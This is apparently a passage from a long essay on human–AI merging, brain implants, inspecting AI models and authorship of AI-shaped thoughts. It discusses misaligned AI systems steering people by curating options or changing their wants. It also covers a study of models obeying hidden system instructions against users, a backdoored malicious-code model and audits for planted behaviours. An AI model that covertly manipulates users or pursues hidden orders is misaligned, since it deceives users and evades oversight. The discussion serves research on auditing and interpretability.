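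A small part can sometimes control a large system. A steering wheel is a tiny fraction of a car's weight and supplies none of its power, but turning it steers the whole car. Similarly, Jiang describes how someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, while her trained movements, reflexes and sense of touch handle the rest. A slow human part might direct a superintelligence in the same way.

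This reply saves the fifth premise but removes Musk's main reason for merging, because if ten bits a second is enough to steer a superintelligence, people can do it by talking.

The steering wheel also gives the driver control only because the rest of the car has no destination of its own and the driver can see the road. Suppose the artificial part considers a million plans and shows the person four. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, of which the machine has supplied 18 and the person 2. If the machine chose the four according to her wishes, she is in much the same position as a company director whose staff prepare the options. If it chose them to serve some other aim, whichever plan she picks will serve that aim.

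Musk's comparison with the layers of the brain has the same problem. The cortex does not always serve the older regions, since people take appetite suppressants when they could eat. It might likewise be easier for a superintelligent layer to change what a person wants than to provide it. The cortex also depends on the same body as the regions it serves, whereas a model in a data centre could keep running without its user.

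### Joining a misaligned system

The fifth premise therefore holds only if the artificial part already has the right goals. But if people could be sure of giving AI the right goals, the second premise would not be worrying, because a separate superintelligence would be safe and nobody would need to merge for protection. If they can't be sure, a person who merges may be joining a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those people meant to give it. She couldn't check first, because nobody can determine a system's goals by examining its weights.

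A separate superintelligent AI has to influence people through screens, speech and other machines, but one merged with a person and able to write to her brain might alter her moods and perceptions directly. Altman admitted that he had "a very hard time resisting" the behavior that algorithms encouraged, even though they reached him through devices he could put down. The merged system would also acquire the person's bank account, her legal rights and the trust of her friends.

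Altman hoped that merging would give people and AI shared interests, so that a system that harmed its human part would also harm itself. This works only if the system depends on that person. Software can run elsewhere, and being part of a body does not stop cancer cells from destroying it. Engineers could perhaps build a system that cannot function without a healthy and willing human partner, which would protect people. But they could also make a separate system stop working whenever people withdrew their permission, without operating on anyone. Merging could also end the conflict but leave the stronger side in control, just as a large firm that absorbs a smaller competitor usually decides what happens to its staff.

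### Making people more capable without merging

Human augmentation means improving what people can do, and it need not involve merging with AI. Education, drugs, genetic changes or better tools could all make someone a better thinker while she still does the thinking herself. In a merger, an AI system does part of the thinking. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the person could still do if the AI were switched off. Someone who had used it to learn mathematics would still know mathematics, unlike someone whose implant did it for her.

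Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* calls augmenting our brains "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what AI unleashes. It compares the change to the invention of writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning. It focuses on devices that need no surgery and says a breakthrough in user interfaces might be enough. But it also describes a hypothetical AI system that would read a half-formed idea for an article from someone's brain and write the article in seconds. That would be a merger, and the writer would lose the article if the system failed.

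A person with a human brain probably couldn't keep up with a superintelligence, however good their tools. Augmentation makes more sense as a way to produce better researchers, who might work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants an international ban on building superintelligence, has suggested making people smarter in the meantime. The limit of ten bits a second matters much less here, because a proof is just as valuable if its author types slowly. The plan also doesn't require anyone to trust an AI system's goals. However, smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

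Kitamura proposes adding organoids, living tissue grown from stem cells, to the brain. In his model this would raise the limit on genuine consent, because the extra thinking would still happen in brain tissue. He assumes the risk to the person's identity would grow with the organoid's size, so he prefers to combine a smaller one with an implant.

Children with genetic enhancements would need about twenty years to become researchers, and enhancing adults would require long trials like those implants are now going through. Augmentation can't help if superintelligence is only a few years away, unless people first agree to delay it, which is why Yudkowsky wants the ban as well.

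## What it means to inspect an AI system

Anyone thinking of joining an AI system would want to know how it will behave. One way to find out is to inspect it, which means examining its internal workings rather than only observing what it does. This may be impossible because the owner keeps the system secret, because the system is too large for anyone to read, or because people can read it but still not understand it. Publishing the system solves only the first of these problems.

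### Secret, too large, or not understood

Synchron keeps its Chiral AI secret, so people who use the company's implant cannot read the software behind it. Other manufacturers have also refused to give patients the code of their implants. Outsiders can't tell whether Synchron's software is simple or complicated.

Anyone can read the source code of Linux, the program at the core of most web servers and Android phones. Programmers wrote it for other programmers to read, so someone with the right training can understand any part of it. But it runs to tens of millions of lines, and a person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need more than 28 years to read 30 million of them. A thousand readers could share the work and finish in eleven days, though they would still have to piece together what they had found.

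People can read every weight in a small, public neural network and still not understand how it works. A network that recognises handwritten digits can work well with about 24,000 weights, which someone could read in under seven hours at one per second. That person still could not explain why the network classifies one scrawl as a 7 and another as a 1.

Large AI models are often secret, too large to read, and impossible to understand just by reading them. If a company published a secret model's weights, outsiders could examine them, but the other two problems would remain.

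### What reading source code can establish

Reading an implant's source code can answer many of a user's practical questions. The code shows whether a speech implant says a sentence aloud immediately or waits for the user to approve it, whether the software sends the user's brain recordings to the company, and whether the company can replace the program remotely. For a device that stimulates the brain, it also shows whether the current has an upper limit.

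Reading a program's code can also rule out a behavior, which observing the program rarely can. If a user watches her device for a year and it sends nothing to the company, it could still send something the next day. Reading the code of the program and all the other software it relies on could show that none of it can send data.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no tool can correctly report for every program whether it is safe. The same limit applies to every question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

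No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send out a user's data. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that first runs P with its connections blocked and then, if P finishes, sends the data. The checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

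Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, and it does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, uses a program called Abs, which computes the absolute value of a whole number, meaning that it removes any minus sign. In simplified notation, with x for the number that goes in and y for the result, it looks like this:

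```
Specification:  y ≥ 0, and y is either x or −x
Program:        if x < 0, then y = −x; otherwise, y = x
```

The specification is a formal statement of what the program should do. Here it requires that the result is not negative and equals either x or minus x. The second line computes the result, and there are only two cases to check. If x is below zero, the program returns minus x, which is positive. Otherwise it returns x, which is not negative. Both results meet the specification, so the program is correct for every whole number, even though nobody could test them all.

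Dafny avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem because it sometimes fails to prove that a correct program is correct. When it rejects a program, either the program is wrong or Dafny could not find the proof, and the programmer has to work out which. The theorem rules out a tool that always gives the right answer, but a tool may still be reliable whenever it finds a proof.

A proof is only as good as its specification. If the specification of Abs required only that the result is not negative, a program that always returned 0 would pass. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that verifies software, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

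The group's best-known proof concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the first version, from 2009, covered 7,500 lines of code and needed 200,000 lines of proof, which a computer checked. The researchers found 16 bugs through testing and early use, and another 144 during the verification. That is a good argument for proof over testing, and also a warning that careful programmers can miss many bugs even in code they can read.

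The project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and much new research, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under ten. At the original rate of 300 lines per person-year, 30 million lines would take 100,000 person-years. Better tools should lower that figure, but so far full proofs have suited small, critical programs.

Even the seL4 proof rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists working hardware, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and some other low-level code that the researchers reviewed by hand. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory, the guarantee no longer holds. But a short list of assumptions is far easier to check than a whole system.

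The same technique could make a brain-stimulating implant safer. Engineers could put a small program between an AI model and the electrodes, and prove that the current never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the model outputs. They could not prove that stimulation below that limit leads the user to thoughts she would endorse, because nobody knows how to write a specification for that.

### Why weights are different

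A programmer writes "if x < 0" for a reason that another programmer can usually work out. Training adjusts all the weights of a neural network together, so nobody chooses them individually. Each weight in the simple cursor decoder has an obvious meaning, but in a large model, a weight multiplies a number that earlier layers have already mixed from many sources, and the weight's effect depends on millions of others. The same weight may contribute to answers about tax law and about cooking.

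Mistral Large 4, a model from a French company, shows the scale of the problem. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion weights, which the company has made public. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at one number a second the time needed to read them is

1,050,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 33,000 years

Reading a large model's weights one by one would take a person more than 10,000 years and teach her nothing about how the model behaves. Dividing the work among a thousand people would not help because, unlike people reading the Linux source code, they could not report what their parts do.

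She could work out what the model does with a particular text, because the weights determine it. Large 4 uses only some of its weights, about 52 billion, for each token (a word or a piece of one). At one multiplication a second, it would take her more than 1,600 years to calculate a single token by hand. Her answer would match the computer's, but she still could not explain why the model had produced that token and not another. Although nothing is hidden from her, she lacks a shorter description of the calculation that would let her predict what the model would do with a different text.

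Rice's theorem does not strictly apply here, because one pass through a network always finishes after a fixed number of steps and a model accepts only a limited length of text. In principle, someone could try every possible prompt, but there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten tokens, and Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. A proof could cover every prompt without trying each one, as it does for Abs, but it would need a formal specification, and "the reply is honest" is harder to specify formally than "the result is not negative".

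### Open weights, open source and what else an examiner needs

Companies that publish a model's weights often call it open, which people easily confuse with open source. Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share the code its programmers wrote, while open weights let anyone download and run the numbers that training produced. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, on the predecessor of Large 4, records that Mistral released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets outsiders use and modify the model freely, but gave no information about the data used to train it.

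Open weights are useful because they let a user run the model on her own computer, where the company cannot change it, and let researchers measure what happens inside it. But the weights alone are not enough to know how a system will behave.

The training data shows what the model had the chance to learn. If the data for a speech implant's language model contained very little of a user's dialect, an examiner could expect the model to replace her words with more common ones. The training code shows what the training process rewarded. If it rewarded replies that people rated highly, the examiner would have reason to look for flattery.

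An examiner also needs the system instructions, the text that a company places before a user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. These instructions aren't in the weights, and a model with the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a test with 100 scenarios. Each gives a model a job and a hidden order, such as working as a medical consultant and pushing traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine, and then a user asks an innocent question. The scores run from 0, if the model refuses the order and tells the user about it, to 1, if it openly promotes the hidden aim. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.38, and an experimental form of training reduced this to 0.05.

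Finally, the examiner needs proof that the version she examined is the version in use. This is a problem even for ordinary software, because people write source code but computers run a translation of it. On some processors, an automatic tool checks that the translated version of seL4 matches the original, so users do not have to trust the program that translated it. For a model, the examiner can compute a short fingerprint from the file of weights, which will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single weight. Someone then has to show that the computer in use has loaded the file with that fingerprint, which is hard when the company owns the computer. It is even harder with an implant, because its decoder needs regular recalibration, which may replace the approved version within a day.

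### What interpretability can do in 2026

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the field's strongest results concern narrow tasks. One such task is to continue the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". Researchers found that some parts of a language model detect the name that appears twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, so the model continues with "Anna". This is a real explanation because it predicts what the model will do with other names and what will go wrong if someone disables one of the parts, but it covers only one small behaviour out of a great many.

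In work Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took a more general approach and tried to read the concepts a model is using but has not put into words. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They measured how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to capture what the activation generally disposes the model to say, not just its effect in one text.

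The average for each layer is a table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, they compute

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Multiplying h by J estimates its effect on the final layer. Norm rescales the result, and U, the table the model uses to read out its final layer, turns it into a score for every token. Softmax then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough list of the concepts the model could put into words at that point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian.

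In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the model's middle layers using the lens. When they replaced the part of the activation that represented "spider" with one that represented "ant", the model answered "6".

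The swap is the most convincing part of the experiment, because a word could appear in the lens without influencing the answer. Across 50 factual prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the pattern for "ant" simply contained some of the pattern for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. This worked only at later layers than swapping the animals did, so the model had apparently identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

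The lens also turned up the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, even on prompts where the model's visible behaviour was unremarkable. Such warnings would at least show an examiner where to look next.

The method has large gaps, however. Even in the best models, three swaps in ten failed. The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two unconnected words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some of its readouts are unintelligible.

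The part of an activation that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, but it had a large effect on the model's answers in tasks that required reasoning. When the researchers split representations of unspoken concepts into the readable part and the rest, swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest.

Other tasks hardly depended on the readable part. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the same language as a Spanish passage, the model named García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An examiner who relied on the lens would therefore have predicted the wrong language. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the method is enough to monitor a model for dangerous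 plans.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on the same models either, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. They can try the method on open-weight models, and *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, reproduces a small example that way. This suggests that the lens also works on models other than Claude, but a small example can't confirm the percentages.

Reading a model's concepts is useful to an examiner only if it helps her find problems, and the evidence that it does is modest. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools and asked it to identify behaviours that researchers had planted in other models. Tools that read the models' internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models and made almost no difference in another. The best tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did better.

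*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar test on models with planted biases in clinical cases. All three internal tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one made it worse at finding an age bias. The researchers chose a fairly small AI model as the auditor, partly for its cost, and a stronger one might have made better use of the tools. Still, examiners with full access to a model can miss unwanted behaviour.

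*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the remaining problems as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often can't tell whether other mechanisms contribute to it. The methods are harder to apply when a behaviour unfolds over many tokens, as nearly all useful reasoning does. Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, since a change that works in one model or situation may fail in another. The review is probably right that nothing rules out a full explanation in principle, but that doesn't show when researchers will have one, or whether they will have it before people start connecting such models to their brains.

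### From no access to explained behaviour

The different kinds of inspection form a rough scale. In the table, each level usually tells an examiner more than the one above it.

| Level | What the examiner has | What she can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The maker's description | What the maker chooses to report | An unreleased model, for the public |
| Use | A way to try inputs and see outputs | How the system behaved in the cases she tried | A commercial chatbot, for its users |
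| Source code | The program, without any trained weights | What the program stores, sends and limits | An implant whose maker publishes its code but not its AI model |
| Weights | The trained model, to run and measure | Its exact output for any input, and the effect of changing its parts | Mistral Large 4, for anyone |
| Full record | Code, weights, training data, training code, system instructions and proof of version | How the system came about, and whether it is the one in use | A company's own model, for its staff, if they keep good records |
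| Partly explained behaviour | A tested account of how the internals produce some behaviours | Why the system acts as it does in those cases | The model that continues with "Anna" |
| Explained behaviour | A tested account that covers all the behaviour that matters | How the system will act in situations nobody has tried | Abs and, given its assumptions, seL4; no large AI model |

A company can share as much of the record as it chooses, even all of it, but it cannot give outsiders an explanation that its own researchers don't have. Even if a law required complete openness, the behaviour of large models would still not be fully explained.

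Different parts of a single device can also be at different levels. In a speech implant, engineers may be able to explain every step from the electrodes to the first guess at a sound, but not how the language model turns the sounds into a sentence. An inspection of the implant would then be most reliable for the parts that do the simplest processing.

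## Whether thoughts shaped by hidden software are one's own

The language model in a speech implant helps choose the user's words, and it is the part of the implant that engineers can explain least. If it produces a word she did not intend, or suggests an opinion she then adopts, it is unclear how far the word or opinion is hers.

A person is the author of a thought or act to the extent that it comes from her own beliefs, wishes and reasoning. This is a matter of degree because nearly everyone gets ideas from other people. People can also be wrong about whether they are the author. Ouija board players push the pointer themselves but feel that something else is moving it, and someone may feel sure that an idea was hers when she picked it up from an advertisement.

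Legal responsibility for a statement is also separate from having thought it. The law usually holds people to contracts they signed without reading, although they wrote none of the terms. A court might likewise hold an implant's user to words the device produced for her, even if she had not thought them.

### Endorsement and reasons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a desire belongs to a person if she wants it to move her to act. On this view, a drug addict's craving is his own if he is content with it, but not if he hates it. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view but added that the person's approval must not result from manipulation or deception. Their work suggests an endorsement test, by which a thought is a person's own if she would still endorse it after learning how it arose.

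Suppose a woman decides to buy a car after talking to her AI assistant, then learns that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. The decision passes the test of being her own if she doesn't mind because the car suits her anyway, but fails if she feels cheated and starts looking again.

Another test is whether the thought would change if her reasons changed. If she learned that the car would not fit in her garage, she would presumably give up the plan. Someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion to open the window might open it even in a snowstorm and invent an excuse afterwards.

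The two tests can give different results. A con man may tell his victim only true things, carefully selected. Her belief responds to reasons, because a new fact would change her mind, but she would reject the belief if she knew how he had selected the facts. An AI system that filters what she sees could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Both tests have weaknesses. Software that changed a user's standards along with her opinions could make her endorse almost anything. Dworkin's condition excludes such cases, but someone has to discover the manipulation first. If nobody can explain why a system made a suggestion, the user can't learn how her thought arose, so she can't complete the endorsement test, even if the thought is her own.

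People can't trace most of their other thoughts either, and if a thought were theirs only when they knew its full history, they would have very few of their own. But knowing part of the history is often enough, and the woman with the car needed to know about only one payment, not the software's billions of weights.

### Who chose the word?

In shared control, a device combines the user's brain signals with information from elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered (27%) explicitly discussed shared control, mostly for tasks such as emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. The review describes a trade-off between the user's autonomy and the actions a device takes based on its sensors. A speech decoder shares control in a similar way when it combines a noisy signal with its own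 prediction of what the user will say.

Suppose a nurse asks a patient what she would like to drink. The recorded signal favours "whisky" over "water" by 2 to 1, but the language model rates "water" ten times as probable in a hospital. By Bayes' rule, the decoder multiplies the odds:

odds of "water" to "whisky" = (10 / 1) × (1 / 2) = 5 to 1

The computer outputs "water". If both sets of odds are accurate, this will be right five times in six, while a decoder that relied on the signal alone would be right only one time in six. The prediction fails when she wants to say something unusual, which may be when other people would learn the most about her from what she says.

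If she was trying to say "water", she chose the word, and the decoder recovered it from a poor recording. If she was trying to say "whisky", she decided to answer the nurse but did not choose the answer. In that case the word has no author, since nobody at the company chose it either and the model's bias toward "water" came from patterns in what other people had written.

She could try again. If each attempt gives fresh evidence of 2 to 1 for "whisky", and the decoder keeps the evidence from earlier attempts, the signal's odds double every time. They reach 8 to 1 after three attempts and 16 to 1 after four, which finally outweighs the model's 10 to 1. In general, she needs n attempts, where

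2ⁿ > the model's odds against her word

At odds of 1,000 to 1 she would need ten. The number roughly measures how well the device responds to her. If the device discarded the earlier evidence, she would still get water no matter how many times she repeated herself.

Current speech implants seem to get the intended words right most of the time. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and labelled 92% of them at least mostly correct. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% right.

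His labels are good evidence because he knew what he had been trying to say. But 8% of his sentences, about 14,600, fell short of "mostly correct", and even a sentence that met that standard can contain one wrong word that matters.

### AI copilots for a cursor and a robotic arm

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a stronger form of shared control. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp, so no one needed surgery. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table.

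*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, describes a decoder that recognised four actions and turned them into cursor movements. The paralysed man moved the cursor left, for example, by attempting to move his left leg. The copilot, a separate neural network, received the decoded movements but not the correct target. It estimated how likely he was to want each of nine possible targets, then pulled the cursor towards them, more strongly towards the likelier ones.

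With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets a minute, or 3.9 times according to the abstract of the published version, as quoted in Special Education Today. The other participants hit 2.3 times as many. Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time people took to first touch the target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

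For the robotic arm, a camera located the blocks and the crosses that marked their destinations. Whenever a participant brought the arm within about 2.5 centimetres of a block, the copilot picked it up automatically, and it put the block down in the same way. The supplement to the journal article, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successful attempts to move one specified block to one specified cross:

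| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot made a large difference, although the paralysed man still failed in more than two thirds of his attempts at this task. In a longer task with four blocks, where participants could correct their mistakes, he got 93% of the blocks into the right place, taking a median of about six and a half minutes. The team also selected people for whom the method worked. Two other people with paraplegia tried it for a day, but their recordings did not distinguish the leg movements well enough, and the team did not test them further.

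When the system works, the participant decides which block to move, and the copilot carries out the details. Moving the block is plausibly his own act even though he does not control the gripper's fingers, since people who reach for a cup don't plan each finger movement either.

One failure shows where a person can lose authorship of an action. In some of the paralysed man's trials, the team used an earlier rule that also took into account which way he was steering. Once, the arm picked up the wrong block. That grasp was not his act, even though it followed from his signals. At least he could easily see the mistake and put the block back.

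The study can't show how well a copilot would serve someone's own goals, because the researchers told participants what to do and the copilot had a short list of possibilities. A person at home may want something that isn't on the list. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control could reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. This concern has earlier support in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, which reports that systems that take over completely can outperform direct control by the user, but that users preferred to have more control.

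### Replies that an AI suggests

Brad Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. He said in a video he made with the device that the hardest part of having ALS is thinking faster than he can type. FOX 29's *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS* describes the chat application that he and Neuralink developed in response. The application listens to the conversation, uses the AI model Grok 3 to generate possible replies, and speaks the one he selects in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of "a bouquet of carrots".

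Smith's reply was his own, even though Grok suggested the joke. He knew its source and still thought it creative and funny, so the reply passes the endorsement test. It probably passes the reasons test too, since he could have picked another option if the friend had wanted something serious. Someone who sends a birthday card with a printed verse is in much the same position.

Smith's friends may find it harder to tell what comes from him than if he used a printed card, because the application speaks in what sounds like his own voice. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* calls the voice "astonishingly natural-sounding" and notes that he relies on tools such as Grok and ChatGPT. Someone who hears a witty answer can't tell whether Smith thought of it or selected it.

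A single reply is also easier to judge than the effect of many. Over hundreds of conversations, the suggestions could make Smith seem more cheerful or agreeable than he is, because typing his own reply takes longer. He would have approved every sentence without approving the overall impression they gave. He has a good reason for accepting the system's faults, which is that he says it keeps him in the conversation. By the time he had typed a perfect answer, the others might have moved on.

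Other implant users have similar tools. Synchron announced in 2024 that it had added a chat feature, based on OpenAI's models, that suggests messages suited to the context, including the user's emotion. Mark, a 64-year-old user, said it saved him time and energy, according to NBC San Diego.

### Opinions that come from autocomplete

Smith can see that he is choosing from suggestions, but experiments with writing assistants show that people can also adopt a slant they haven't noticed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed GPT-3 to suggest text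 favorable to social media to one group and text critical of it to the other.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to write sentences in its favour, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted less than the writing did, but the shift was statistically significant for both assistants.

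Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the model. The effect on the writing was largest among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes.

Most participants did not notice the slant, and those who probably shared it were less likely to notice. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Only 34% of the first group and 20% of the second thought that it had inspired or changed their argument.

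The experiment used an unusually biased assistant. The survey came only minutes after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, which makes the split between those who agreed and disagreed less reliable. But participants were assigned to the assistants at random, so earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the main result.

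Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the finding in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so confirmation by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

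Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that her team explained the bias to participants either before or after they wrote, and that neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions.

This complicates the endorsement test, because people who knew something about how their opinion had arisen still held it. Perhaps the suggestions had convinced them and the opinion was now their own. They may also have kept it because they couldn't separate it from the rest of their views, since a general warning doesn't tell writers which of their thoughts came from the assistant or what they would have written without it. The warnings therefore show that disclosure was a poor remedy, but not that people endorsed what had happened to them.

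*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence could work. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. Most people can agree with some points on both sides of a question. Someone who sees five arguments against social media and none in favour could honestly endorse all five and reach a conclusion she would not have reached alone. Her conclusion might then fail the endorsement test even though each argument passed it. The study did not strictly test cause and effect, and its findings apply most strongly to assistants that favour one side.

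People may even prefer text that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them.

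People can like a paragraph without endorsing the opinions in it, since they may put up with some distortion for the sake of better prose. When Röttger and colleagues used their data to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, users became less willing to accept the text. A company that trains its assistant to maximise acceptance could therefore end up with one that misrepresents its users more. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the distortion was greater.

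### Advice people can see, and habits that remain

People can resist influence more easily when it comes as visible advice, but they often follow it anyway. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those where it matched. They knew they were following the AI, but the researchers had told them only that it was trained for the task, not that it was biased.

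*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified simulated medical images with advice from a biased AI went on making its errors when they worked alone. The error had become part of their own judgement, so switching off the AI would not remove it.

A study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab is often cited as evidence that AI weakens thinking. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, summarises the experiment. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain areas in frequency bands associated with concentration. Those who later wrote without ChatGPT still showed less engagement. They also felt less ownership of their essays and could not accurately recall what they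 had written.

The sample was small for a comparison of three groups, and *Cognitive Debt* warns that differences between the people in each group may have affected the results. Weaker connections during an easier task are hard to interpret as harm, because they may only reflect less effort. The finding about people who stopped using ChatGPT is more worrying, but they had also had less practice writing unaided during the study. The experiment supports a concern about losing practice, but it does not show that AI damages the brain.

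In Kosmyna's study, ChatGPT users noticed that their essays were not fully their own, whereas most participants in Jakesch's study thought the assistant had not changed their argument. The most likely explanation is that people notice when a machine does most of the writing, but not when it slants a text they are largely writing themselves. If so, people's sense of authorship gives them some warning that they are depending on the software, but very little warning that it is biasing what they write.

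Larger surveys don't settle whether dependence is harmful. *Cognitive Debt* cites Michael Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who handed more of their thinking to technology scored much lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use more AI. The submission also cites Andy Clark's example of the board game Go, where players began to explore neglected strategies after AI programs introduced new ones, rather than just copying the programs' moves.

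### From screens to implants

These results apply fairly directly to someone like Smith, who uses an implant to choose from suggestions on a screen. They may even understate the influence on him. Jakesch's participants were doing a six-minute task for $1.50 and could easily type something else. Rejecting a suggestion takes much more effort for a person who selects letters with a cursor. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) also notes earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more, and whole-sentence suggestions save an implant user the most time.

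A speech implant is different because its user has usually chosen her words before the decoder produces them. If she tries to say "whisky" and hears "water", she notices at once. People still working out what they think about social media have not yet chosen words to compare with a writing assistant's suggestion. A decoder that only reads speech may therefore be less likely than an ordinary writing assistant to change its user's opinions, although it can misreport them to other people.

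Experiments with on-screen suggestions cannot show what would happen if a device put ideas directly into the brain, because on a screen the writer reads the suggestions as text. Gutoreva and colleagues explain that people judge information partly by source monitoring, which means remembering whether they heard something, read it or worked it out for themselves. An idea produced by brain stimulation might come with none of these clues and feel like the user's own thought. The user might also find it strange and reject it, as people sometimes do with intrusive thoughts. Nobody knows which is more likely, because no existing device can produce such an idea.

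## The right to control one's own mind

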